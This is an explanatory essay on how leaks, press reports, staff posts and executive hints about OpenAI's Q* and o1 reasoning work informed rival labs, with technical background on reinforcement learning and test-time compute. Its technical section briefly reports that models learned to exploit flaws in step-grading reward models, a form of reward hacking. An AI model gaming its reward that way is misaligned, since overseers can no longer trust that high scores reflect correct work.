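# Rumors, leaks and executive hints as signals between AI labs

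## What a rival learns from hearing that something works

AI labs often hear about each other's results before any product exists, through press reports, conference talks, posts by staff, gossip, accidental exposures and remarks by executives. A rival often gets existence information this way, which is knowledge that someone has achieved a result, without knowledge of how. Method information is knowledge of some or all of how they achieved it.

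In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a language model that writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. o1 averaged 74% on a US mathematics exam on which the company's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning (training by reward) but did not give the detailed method. It also withheld the raw chains of thought from users, citing "competitive advantage" among its reasons. The o1 system card, a safety report that OpenAI (2024) updated that December, added little beyond the broad kinds of data used to train the model. A rival that relied on OpenAI's own publications therefore ended the year knowing that the approach worked but little about how to reproduce it.

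A demonstration signal is any information, short of a released product, that makes a rival more confident that a line of research works. The talk that preceded the release of o1 counts, including the November 2023 press reports about an OpenAI project called Q*, but the release itself does not. Redirection is a change in how a lab allocates people or computing power that it would not have made at that time without the signal. A lab that starts work in March because of a signal, when it would otherwise have started in September, has redirected even though it would eventually have done the same work.

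Signals differ in where they come from. A rumor is an unverified claim whose source the listener does not know. A leak is real internal information released without permission, such as a memo or the name of an unannounced model. A hint is a partial statement by someone entitled to speak for the lab. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave a hint in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), a podcast interview held days after Google released its Gemini 3 model. He said OpenAI already had internal models at that level and expected to release them soon. He also let slip something about its methods, saying the company had spent half a year strengthening pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.

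Chen's remark was a preannouncement, a public statement about a result or product made before anyone outside the lab can use it. Nobody outside OpenAI could check the remark that day, so it was close to what economists call cheap talk, a statement that takes no money or effort to make, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is a statement or act that would be harder or more expensive to produce if the claim behind it were false, such as letting an independent examiner run the unreleased model on new problems.

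### Why existence information has value

A lab has more ideas than it has the computing power to test. Chen said in the same interview that every one to two months he and a colleague review and rank about 300 projects at OpenAI, which has a research staff of about 500. Exploratory work takes more computing power than training the finished models, and the lab still has to turn down some projects. An outside signal can therefore influence what the lab works on by moving an old idea up the list, even if it doesn't supply a new one.

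Chen says reasoning was "a very unpopular bet" when OpenAI made it, because the existing training methods were still producing gains. He has an interest in telling the story that way, but the evidence published at the time was unsettled enough to support either course. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that earlier studies disagreed about whether extra computation at answering time helped, with weak results on mathematics in particular.

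Testing an idea in-house does not quickly settle whether it works, because a bad idea and a badly executed good one fail in much the same way. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left the company, described this problem in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel. When an experiment goes wrong there may be a bug, and the researcher cannot tell from the data alone whether to keep debugging or drop the direction. Sutskever said he is sustained by a "top-down belief" that something like this has to work. News that a rival has made the idea work gives that belief to researchers who lack his confidence in their own taste.

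While developing its R1 model, the Chinese lab DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and saw no meaningful improvement on its mathematics benchmark, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The small models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. Reinforcement learning produced large gains on models with 32 billion parameters or more. A team that had stopped after the small models would have wrongly concluded that the method didn't work.

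To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team gives a direction a 10% chance of being sound, and any one attempt at a sound direction succeeds 30% of the time because of bugs, bad settings or models that are too small. One failure lowers the team's estimate only to about 7%, but a project with a 7% chance will struggle to get computing power when hundreds of others are competing for it. A team that knows the direction is sound attributes the same failure to a bug and tries again. Over five independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. A team without that knowledge would put its chance at about 8%, and only if it makes all five attempts.

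The calculation overstates the value of existence information in one respect. A rival learns only that the method worked for another lab, with that lab's data, staff and computing power. DeepSeek's small models show that a method can be sound but out of reach for a team below a certain scale.

### Bostrom's information hazards

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) classified the ways true information can do harm when it spreads. He wrote mostly about weapons and other dangers, but he also covered business rivalry, where the harm is that a competitor grows stronger. Three of his categories apply directly to what one lab learns from another.

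An idea hazard is the risk a general idea creates even without a detailed specification. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He adds that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible can make others more likely to try to replicate it. His category therefore covers both existence information and the vaguest kind of method information. In AI, an equivalent idea would be "let the model write as much as it likes, and reward it only when the final answer is right." A team with a strong base model could hear that in a casual conversation and start work on it the next morning.

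An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to ideas or data that are already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has a vast number of possible avenues to search, and that pointing out the potent ones shortens the search. The essay *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* recounts that in May 2023 OpenAI published a paper on models that grade each step of a solution, along with a dataset of 800,000 graded steps. Rivals who later heard a rumor that step grading lay behind a breakthrough would have known which of several thousand papers to reread, even though the rumor would have added nothing to the public record.

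A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen or the blueprint of a weapon. For an AI lab, the equivalents are a model's parameters, its training code and the text it produces. DeepSeek's researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on answers written by R1, without reinforcement learning, and it scored 72.6% on the 2024 edition of the mathematics exam. A model of the same size that they trained with large-scale reinforcement learning instead scored 47.0%. A reasoning model's written work can help a follower more than a description of the training method, so a lab has a commercial motive to hide that work.

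Bostrom leaves false information aside, but it matters here because a false rumor can pull researchers onto a new project just as a true one can.

### The technical background

The best documented case of these signals concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, explained the need for them in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He said that most people can multiply two five-digit numbers, but that they need a scratch pad to do it. Early language models such as GPT-3 had no scratch pad. A smaller multiplication, 47 × 68, is enough to show how the main techniques differ.

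Without a chain of thought, a model has to produce the answer to 47 × 68, which is 3,196, in one step. With one, it writes 47 × 60 = 2,820, then 47 × 8 = 376, then adds the two. Each line is easy, and later lines can draw on earlier ones.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** is training that rewards a model when its answer passes an automatic check, such as a comparison with a known solution or a code test. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 answers to each question, and a simple program compares each final result with the correct one. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Say 4 of the 16 attempts at 47 × 68 end in 3,196 and receive a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. (This ignores DeepSeek's additional reward for correct formatting.) The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43,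 so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes text like the correct attempts more likely and text like the wrong ones less likely. Nobody shows the model how to reason. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that an early version of the model went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the mathematics exam over the course of such training.

A **process reward model** scores each step of a solution, not only the final answer. The automatic check looks only at the final answer. Suppose an attempt reads 47 × 60 = 2,830, then 47 × 8 = 366, total 3,196. Both steps are wrong, but the errors cancel and the attempt earns full reward. A good process reward model would mark down the first step, but building one is hard. When Snell and colleagues trained one on OpenAI's public dataset, they found it was easy to exploit, and answers could get high scores without being right. They suspected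 a mismatch between the GPT-4 text in the dataset and the Google models they were using.

**Test-time compute** is the computing power a lab spends while a model answers, rather than during training. To multiply 47 × 68, a model could check its result by another route (47 × 70 − 47 × 2 = 3,290 − 94), or it could make 64 separate attempts and take the most common answer. By OpenAI's figures, taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's exam score from 74% to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The gain depends on the model. DeepSeek's researchers found that a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

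Tree search explores many branching solutions and keeps the promising ones, as game-playing programs do with moves. *DeepSearch* (2025) combines it with verifiable rewards. The question is the root of the tree, and each possible next step is a branch. For 47 × 68, one branch might split 68 into 60 + 8, another might treat it as 70 − 2, and a third might split 47 into 40 + 7. A process reward model can score the half-finished branches, so that the program extends the good ones and abandons the rest. Snell and colleagues concluded that this kind of search suits harder problems, while on easier ones a model often does better by revising a single answer. On the very hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped little.

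A lab can combine these parts in many ways, and it cannot tell which combination a rival used just from hearing that the rival has taught a model to reason. DeepSeek tried process reward models and tree search for R1 and dropped them. With process reward models, its researchers had trouble defining what counts as a step, and the model learned to exploit flaws in the step scorer. Tree search was difficult because text has far more possible continuations than chess. The researchers noted that their failures do not prove that the methods cannot work. Still, a rumor that named tree search would have sent them toward a method that they could not get to work.

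### What the evidence has to show

The claims that these signals redirect competing labs and that labs send them on purpose need to be tested separately, because an accidental leak can redirect a rival and a deliberate hint can have no effect. It is also hard to infer intent just from the fact that a lab benefited. An executive who boasts of an unreleased model may be thinking only of customers, investors or recruits.

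A short follower lag, the time between one lab's first result of a kind and a rival's comparable result, is weak evidence of redirection on its own. McGrew observed that reasoning took OpenAI years and then spread to Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic "in a few months." In an older case, OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020 and DeepMind produced a better model within seven months, while the first successful explicit replication, by Meta, took 23 months. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Cottier, 2022), which reports these lags, found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up rival models. But OpenAI had also published a paper describing GPT-3, so rivals learned that it worked and how it worked at the same time. Seven months is also short enough that DeepMind may already have been working on its model.

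Published papers are the most obvious alternative explanation. According to the chronology in *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024*, Google researchers described chain-of-thought prompting in January 2022, and DeepMind compared step-by-step grading with answer-only grading that November. A study by Snell and colleagues came out in August 2024, a month before o1, and three of its four authors had a Google DeepMind affiliation. A lab that turned to reasoning in those years could have got the idea from published work.

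Labs also learn from each other when staff change employer. Bostrom lists headhunting among the ordinary ways firms learn from competitors, and Chen said that Meta had approached half of his direct reports. A new colleague brings skills and methods as well as the news that something works, so a change of course after a hire is weak evidence of what a rumor alone would have done. Former colleagues may also pursue the same idea without any signal passing between them. McGrew was not surprised when Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, because he and Anthropic's future founders had worked on the idea together at OpenAI.

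Finally, a lab can train on a competitor's outputs, deliberately or by accident. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the web pages in their base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI models, and that their model may have learned from them indirectly. They say they did not add such text on purpose. Training on a competitor's outputs can improve a follower's model and shorten its lag, but it cannot explain why the follower chose to build a reasoning model in the first place. Any redirection of the follower's research would have to show up in that choice.

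## What the Q* and Strawberry reports said, and what OpenAI released

Reuters published the first report about Q* on November 22, 2023, 295 days before OpenAI released an early version of o1. OpenAI's board had fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, the previous Friday, and he had won his job back the night before the report. Rivals got the news of a research result in the same story as a claim about why the board had acted. The technical part has held up much better than the claim about the board.

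### The disputed letter

Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, that several staff researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. Two anonymous sources said the letter was one of a longer list of grievances behind Altman's dismissal. The reporters had not seen the letter, and the researchers who wrote it did not immediately respond.

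The Verge contradicted Reuters the same day. According to HuffPost, a person familiar with Altman's removal told The Verge that the board never received a letter about the model and that it played no role in the decision. Staff could still have written a letter that never reached the directors. Reuters would then be right that the letter existed but wrong about its effect.

One of the Reuters sources said that Mira Murati, a senior OpenAI executive, had told employees about Q* and about a letter to the board. A company spokesperson said Murati had told staff what the media were about to report, without commenting on whether it was accurate. The claim then changed as outlets repeated it. The Express Tribune's version of the Reuters story, *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, said OpenAI "acknowledged" the project and the letter in an internal message. Hetzner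 (2023) wrote in Fortune's *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* that the memo acknowledged a letter sent "by the board", mistaking the recipient for the sender. All three accounts go back to one anonymous person's description of one message, though a reader could easily have taken them for three confirmations.

Altman and Murati answered questions about the affair the following week. BGR's _Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?_ recounted that Altman avoided explaining why the board had fired him, while Murati said the events had nothing to do with AI safety. Her statement is evidence that the letter played no role, but it is not conclusive because she was not one of the directors who made the decision.

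### What the November reports said about Q* itself

Tong and her colleagues at Reuters had one anonymous source for Q*'s abilities. The source said that, given vast computing resources, the model could solve certain math problems at the level of grade-school students, and that its success had made researchers very optimistic. Some people at OpenAI thought Q* could be a breakthrough on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which, according to Reuters, OpenAI defines as AI systems smarter than humans. Reuters could not independently verify any of this.

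A second newsroom, The Information, reported on the same project. In a follow-up column, it repeated its finding that senior OpenAI researchers had built a model called Q* that could solve math problems it had not seen before. The column also cited Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and frequent critic of the industry, who argued against getting too excited about it. He pointed out that Microsoft's Bing, which ran on OpenAI's technology, had just denied that Australia exists.

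The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* combined the two newsrooms' reports and contains several details that matter more to a rival than the letter does:

- Two researchers, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, had reportedly built Q* on earlier work by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist.
- A demonstration of the system had been circulating inside the company for several weeks.
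- OpenAI had merged its "Code Gen" and "Math Gen" teams into a group that was working on the reasoning abilities of existing models.
- In 2021 Sutskever had started a project called GPT-Zero, which would give a language model more time and computing power to produce an answer.

The description of GPT-Zero is information about a method, test-time compute, which OpenAI presented ten months later as one of the two things central to o1. The Decoder put the description in the last paragraph of its article, below the letter and a discussion of whether OpenAI had already achieved AGI.

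The claim about grade-school mathematics was less informative than it sounded, because language models could already do some of it. At an event for OpenAI's online forum in October 2024, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo showed slides from 2021, when he had just joined the company to work on reasoning. He had asked GPT-3 for the total weight of potatoes sold by a shop that sells 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilograms a bag. The model answered 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he asked it to think about the problem first, it calculated 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, then the correct total of 322. This needed no extra training, but the method was unreliable and the model could not reason this way for long.

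Whatever was new about Q* must therefore have been how reliably it solved such problems or how it had learned to solve them, and the Reuters report covered neither. Outside researchers could learn more from the fact that people who had seen the system, and who knew what GPT-4 could do, were excited by results at such a modest level.

Altman came close to confirming the project in an interview with Alex Heath of The Verge. When asked what Q* was, he declined to comment on the "unfortunate leak." The Decoder reasoned that he could have dismissed the story if someone had made it up. It is fair to infer from this that the project existed, but not that anything else in the reports was true. BGR took the phrase as a sign that the concerns in the letter were real, which does not follow.

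The credits for o1 offer some later evidence that Q* led to it. OpenAI lists Sutskever among the "foundational contributors" to its reasoning research, and Pachocki and Sidor among the leaders, so all three men named in November 2023 worked on o1. Because senior staff tend to be credited generously, this evidence is moderate, and it doesn't show what Q* could do at the time.

### July 2024: Strawberry and the five levels

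In July 2024, Reuters reported a new name for the project in a story that The Star in Malaysia published as *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'*. The story was better sourced than the first one. Reuters had seen an internal OpenAI document in May and had several sources, including two who had watched what OpenAI staff told them were Q* demonstrations earlier that year. The demonstrations involved tricky science and math questions, well beyond grade-school math, that no commercial model could answer.

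One source in the story said Strawberry was a specialized form of post-training, the work a lab does on a model after pre-training has given it its general knowledge. A source also compared it to STaR, or Self-Taught Reasoner, a 2022 method from Stanford researchers. In STaR, a model writes out reasoning for a set of problems, keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, trains on it, and repeats the process with the improved model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards differs mainly by also learning from failed attempts, so the comparison would have pointed a rival in roughly the right direction. OpenAI's announcement of o1 does not mention STaR, and Noah Goodman, one of STaR's creators, told Reuters that he was not familiar with Strawberry.

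Most of the document described what OpenAI wanted Strawberry to do. The company wanted its models to plan ahead, browse the web on their own and carry out what it called "deep research." It was training and testing them on a dataset of that name so that they could handle long tasks with many steps. It also planned to test them on the work of software and machine learning engineers.

These plans proved accurate, but OpenAI had not carried out all of them when it released o1. Metz (2024), reporting the launch for Bloomberg, quoted OpenAI's admission that the model could not yet browse the web or accept uploaded files. OpenAI released Deep Research later. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 Latent Space podcast interview, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown cited that product as proof that reasoning models work on tasks whose results are hard to check automatically.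 A rival who read the July story as a description of the next release would have expected too much of o1, but the story was a good guide to OpenAI's direction over the following year.

Many people also wrongly assumed that the project's new name referred to a popular joke at the time, that chatbots could not count the letter r in "strawberry." In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, an interview recorded after the launch, Brown said the team had worried when it saw the joke spreading, because it looked like a leak. As far as the team knows, it was a coincidence. Hunter Lightman said someone was eating a box of strawberries when the project needed a name.

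Bloomberg reported on OpenAI's five levels of AI the same month. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists the levels as chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as humans, agents that take actions, innovators that aid invention, and systems that can do the work of a whole organization. At a company meeting, OpenAI's leaders told staff that their systems were at the first level but "on the cusp" of the second. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, added that OpenAI had demonstrated a research project with new reasoning skills at an internal meeting. A spokesperson confirmed the meeting but not what it covered, and Reuters could not determine whether the project was Strawberry.

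Bloomberg reproduced the document that defines the levels, so there is little reason to doubt the report. It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was right about its position, because "human-level problem-solving" has no agreed test. Axios made this objection at the time. It also noted that eight months had passed since the Q* rumors and that OpenAI's latest product was GPT-4o, a chatbot that combined text and images. It concluded that human reasoning was still "somewhere on the horizon," two months before OpenAI released o1.

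The Reuters story contained a better clue to the timing. Four people who had heard OpenAI's private pitches to developers and others said the company had been signaling that it was close to releasing technology with much stronger reasoning.

### What OpenAI disclosed on September 12, 2024

OpenAI said in its announcement that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and change approach when one was not working. Reuters had not mentioned reinforcement learning in either of its stories.

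The announcement also included two charts that the press had not anticipated. One plots o1's accuracy on the AIME, the US mathematics exam, against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computing power used while o1 answers the questions. Accuracy rises steadily in both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computing power by the same factor, and each further gain of the same size takes more computing power than the last.

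These curves were more useful to a rival than a high score, which shows only that a method has worked once. They suggested how much the next tenfold increase in spending would improve results. Brown told Sequoia Capital that he had wondered before the launch whether outsiders would see why the charts mattered, and that he was surprised by how many did.

OpenAI also gave scores on other tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics, o1 answered 77.3% correctly with one attempt per question, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o scored 60.3%. OpenAI announced these results before the public could use the full o1. The version it released that day, o1-preview, scored 44.6% on the AIME, far below the full o1.

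It also revealed a little about how to use test-time compute. OpenAI entered a specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with 50 submissions allowed per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs for each problem and chose which to submit based on their results on test cases, some written by a model, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points. Submitting candidates at random would have scored 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold medal threshold.

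Three weeks later, at the forum event, Parascandolo explained why OpenAI had turned to reinforcement learning. People rarely write down their inner monologue, so there was little human text from which a model could learn to think at length. OpenAI instead let the model develop its own way of reasoning. His colleague Ahmed El-Kishky added that the resulting chains of thought were longer and better than those a user gets by telling an ordinary model to think step by step. Neither explanation covered the training problems, how OpenAI checked answers or how much computing power it used.

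### When OpenAI had the result

Brown told Latent Space that he became convinced around October or November 2023, when the team had "very conclusive signs of life." He described the progress as gradual, with weaker signs before that. Sutskever and others had worked on reinforcement learning and reasoning by 2021, with some success, but had not found the approach that became o1.

Lightman told Sequoia Capital that he had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve its models at mathematics, partly by building specialized systems. The turning point, he said, came when the team trained a model with the new method and it scored higher on mathematics tests than any of those systems. When he read its chains of thought, he saw it get stuck, write that something was wrong, and go back to look for another approach. He had not expected this from a model that only predicts the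 next piece of text. Brown said in the same interview that he became convinced at about the same time. He recalled that the team had long discussed how to produce such behavior, and that it appeared once they simply let the model think for longer.

If both men were describing the moment Brown later dated, Reuters reported on Q* within about eight weeks of it. Brown gave the date from memory more than a year afterwards, and the publicity about Q* may have helped fix it in his mind. But the date fits Altman's remark at a summit on November 16, 2023, that he had witnessed a major advance in the previous couple of weeks.

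People inside OpenAI disagreed about how much the result mattered, so the Reuters source who spoke of great optimism was describing one side of an argument. Computing power for the new method had to come out of other projects, and Brown recalled a debate about whether the company was focusing on it too much. One colleague who left for a competing lab before the launch thought the team was making too big a deal of the Strawberry models.

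### How the claims compare with what came out later

The table shows scores for the main claims. A plan counts as neither existence nor method information, because it does not show that anyone has achieved a result.

| Claim | Date | Source type | Existence or method information | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has a promising project called Q* | Nov. 2023 | Anonymous insiders, two newsrooms | Existence | Right |
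| Q* solves grade-school mathematics problems | Nov. 2023 | Anonymous insider | Existence | Unresolved: OpenAI's o1 announcement gives no scores for Q* |
| Researchers sent the board a warning letter | Nov. 2023 | Two anonymous people | Neither | Unresolved |
| The letter contributed to Altman's dismissal | Nov. 2023 | Two anonymous people | Neither | Unresolved, with more evidence against than for |
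| OpenAI had worked on giving models more time and computing power per answer | Nov. 2023 | Press report on an internal project | Method | Right about the idea; project name unconfirmed |
| Strawberry is the former Q* | July 2024 | Press report with anonymous sources | Existence | Probably right |
| Strawberry is a form of post-training | July 2024 | Anonymous insider | Method | Right |
| Strawberry resembles STaR | July 2024 | Anonymous insider | Method | Unresolved |
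| Strawberry models should browse the web and do "deep research" | July 2024 | Internal document and anonymous insider | Neither (a plan) | Right about the plan, but o1 could not browse at launch |
| OpenAI is "on the cusp" of human-level reasoning | July 2024 | Staff meeting, through the press | Existence | Right that leaders said it; the claim itself is unresolved |
| A release with much stronger reasoning is close | July 2024 | Four people who heard OpenAI's pitches | Existence | Right |

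None of these claims has turned out to be plainly wrong, partly because many were vague. "Making progress on reasoning," for example, would have been a safe claim about any large lab in 2024. The claim that Strawberry was Q* is more specific, but it still rests mainly on Reuters, with support from the overlapping names in the credits. The link between Strawberry and o1 is firmer because Brown and Lightman have both confirmed it.

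### What a careful reader could have known

By the end of November 2023, a careful reader had good reason to believe that Q* existed, that it involved mathematics, and that senior researchers thought it important. Two newsrooms had reported it, and Altman had passed up a chance to deny it. The letter deserved little weight. The sensible technical guess was that OpenAI had found a way to use extra computing power to produce better answers, since both the Reuters phrase "vast computing resources" and the account of GPT-Zero suggested this. The reports did not show whether the method worked outside mathematics or would keep improving with scale, and OpenAI's own staff were arguing about those questions.

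After July 2024, the reader could also infer that the gains came from training after pre-training, that the model might be learning from text it had written itself, and that a release was probably near. This was enough to narrow a research program considerably. A team could have kept its existing pre-trained model and experimented with ways of training it on its own successful solutions.

In its September announcement, OpenAI published scores that replaced most of the guesswork about whether the approach worked, and it used the term "reinforcement learning." Some outsiders had guessed in November 2023 that the approach involved a form of reinforcement learning, but they had also suggested tree search and process reward models, and they couldn't tell from the press reports which guess was right.

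## Talks, posts, job notices and gossip

The reporters who broke the Q* story relied on insiders who talked without permission. By then, OpenAI researchers had been describing the same line of work for months in public posts, job notices and talks that any rival could follow.

### Staff posts and job notices

Noam Brown became known for programs that beat top professionals at poker, and then helped build one at Meta that played Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players negotiate. In early 2023, while still at Meta, he said in *Episode 27* of Imbue's podcast that researchers were scaling up the training of language models but the cost of inference (running a trained model to get an answer) stayed fixed, and he saw a big open question there.

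OpenAI hired Noam Brown in the summer of 2023. Understanding AI's _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_ and the video _Q* - Clues to the Puzzle?_ (2023), by the YouTube channel AI Explained, both quote the posts in which he announced his plans. He wrote that he had spent years researching reasoning and self-play (in which a program learns by playing against itself) in games, and would now try to make those methods "truly general." He said that if this worked, language models might one day be a thousand times better than GPT-4. Inference might also become a thousand times slower and more expensive, he conceded, but he asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug. He cited a 2021 study of the board game Hex by Andy Jones, who found that a program trained with less computing power can compensate by using more during play. Readers of the thread could therefore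 learn about test-time compute, and who at OpenAI would be working on it, about four months before Reuters reported on Q*.

In September 2023 Brown posted that he and his teammates were hiring engineers for research on "multi-step reasoning" in language models. They had recently reached 78% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and their new plans were "even more ambitious." OpenAI had already published the score in May in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, its paper on grading each step of a solution, but a rival could learn from the post that OpenAI was adding people to the work after publishing. That autumn a Stanford seminar notice described Brown as investigating "multi-step reasoning and self-play in language models."

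Anyone can post an ambitious claim like the thousandfold improvement, though a well-known researcher who signs his forecasts has some reputation to lose. A hire is harder to fake because the lab has to pay a salary. A job notice falls somewhere between the two. It costs almost nothing to publish, but a lab that misdescribes the work will attract the wrong applicants.

Rivals see these posts at the same time as everyone else, but they often know the people involved. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote in November 2023 that Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning, and that the company had "pretty much hired Noam Brown to work on that."

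Brown wrote both the July thread and the September notice before he saw the results that convinced him, so he was describing an intention, and neither showed that the approach worked.

A job notice can also give an incomplete picture of a lab's plans. After o1 came out, Brown advertised for a team on multi-agent research, in which several models cooperate or compete, and called this "a path to even better AI reasoning," according to The Decoder's *What comes after o1*. In June 2025 he told Latent Space that the team's name was in many ways a misnomer, because the team was also trying to get models to think for hours or days. A rival who had read only the notice would not have known about the work on longer thinking.

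### How outsiders put the clues together

Within two days of Reuters publishing its Q* story, Lambert (2023) had a detailed theory of what OpenAI had built, which he set out in _The Q* hypothesis_. He read the name as a combination of Q-values, which in reinforcement learning estimate the future reward of an action, and A*, a classic algorithm for finding a path through a graph. He first guessed that OpenAI was searching over the turns of a conversation, but dropped the idea for technical reasons. His revised theory was that a language model writes a tree of reasoning steps, a process reward model scores each step, and OpenAI trains the language model on the results. The "vast computing resources" in the Reuters story would then have been used to have AI systems, rather than people, score the steps.

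Lambert had been planning to write about process reward models anyway. People who train language models had been discussing these reward models with him "off the record" for six months, roughly since OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

Others made similar guesses. _Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough_, a forum post that collects early reactions, quotes the researcher Mark Riedl, who suggested tree search and added that academics had been exploring these ideas for a while. Silas Alberti suggested a search like the one in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. He argued that it would suit mathematics and coding because answers in those fields are easy to check. Easy checking also makes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards possible.

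After Reuters mentioned OpenAI's Math Gen team, the presenter of AI Explained looked for earlier references to it and found an old post in which Altman praised the team's "process supervision result" and linked to *Let's Verify Step by Step*. That paper was also the most recent one he could find that Sutskever had co-written. The Information had named Lukasz Kaiser as a key member of the GPT-Zero project, and Kaiser had co-written a 2021 OpenAI paper in which a model writes many solutions to a grade-school math problem and a second model, called a verifier, picks the best. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed one with 175 billion.

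His most useful find was a pair of recorded talks by Kaiser that hardly anyone had watched. Kaiser said in them that users were getting chains of thought just by prompting, but "maybe you need to do some fine tuning, some learning." He thought this was a very hard problem and expected a lot of work on it in the coming years. *Let's Verify Step by Step* had similarly called it "a natural next step" to use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions, and said this was deliberately left out.

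Together, those two remarks come close to what OpenAI later said it had done for o1. AI Explained quoted both and asked whether the follow-up work had been reinforcement learning, but the video's main theory was that OpenAI had combined an improved step grader with far more test-time compute. The presenter admitted that he couldn't explain the name Q* and might be entirely wrong. He had run the theory by a senior researcher at a leading lab, who thought it was a real possibility.

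A few days later, Understanding AI proposed a mix of language models and AlphaGo-style search, ideally trained with reinforcement learning. It identified human checking as the main obstacle, because a lab cannot train at a large scale if a person has to check every answer. OpenAI had still been paying people to check mathematical steps for its May paper. The article argued that if OpenAI had solved this problem, it must have done so in the previous few months, which fits the date Brown later gave.

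The commentators identified the right people, the right subject and the importance of test-time compute. They emphasized explicit tree search and step grading more than they should have, judging by OpenAI's later descriptions of o1. They also knew where to look because the Q* story had already come out. Before November 22, a rival would have had to pick Brown's posts and Kaiser's talks out of thousands of items without knowing that they mattered.

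### Executive remarks

Google DeepMind's leaders described a similar plan before Q* became public. In June 2023 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Wired that Gemini, the company's next large model, would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the abilities of language models. The Decoder's *Deepmind founder shares details on Gemini, Google's next-gen response to GPT-4* lists reinforcement learning and tree search as the techniques, and planning and problem-solving as the aims. Hassabis also promised "some new innovations" without describing them. In October his colleague Shane Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model needs to search through possibilities to be really creative. His example was a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that most experts at first thought was a mistake.

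DeepMind's papers had shown for years that it could do this in games. In the interviews, its leaders said they intended to apply the same methods to their main language model, but they did not say that this had worked. When Google launched Gemini in December, Hassabis was asked about planning in Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini*. He replied that it was in the company's heritage and that people should "watch this space." The June remark reflected DeepMind's aims fairly well but was a poor guide to what its next product would do.

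Altman's best-known hint, by contrast, was about a result and didn't name the subject. On November 16, 2023, the day before the board fired him, he told the APEC CEO Summit in San Francisco that four times in OpenAI's history he had been in the room when the company pushed back "the veil of ignorance." Simia's *Sam Altman and the veil of ignorance* quotes him more fully, including his remark that "the most recent time was just in the last couple of weeks." He shared the stage with senior executives of Google and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Says 'Heavy Regulation' on AI Not Needed Yet, But Will Be* (2023), so two competitors heard the hint in person.

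The press did not treat the remark as news at first. Mollman (2023), in *What Sam Altman said about AI at a CEO summit*, reviewed the appearance for Fortune after the firing but wrote mostly about regulation and did not mention the remark. The NZ Herald quoted it but left out the words about the last couple of weeks, the part a rival could have used. People started to read the remark as a reference to a particular discovery only after the Q* story.

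People also read too much into Altman's remarks. He said at the summit that the latest breakthrough had come in "the last couple of weeks", but The Decoder suggested it might coincide with a post from mid-September, two months earlier, in which an anonymous account called Jimmy Apples claimed that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally. A clip also circulated in which Altman supposedly called OpenAI's new creation a creature and not a tool. Mollman had reported that Altman was talking about how ChatGPT feels to people when they first use it, before they get used to it and see its limitations.

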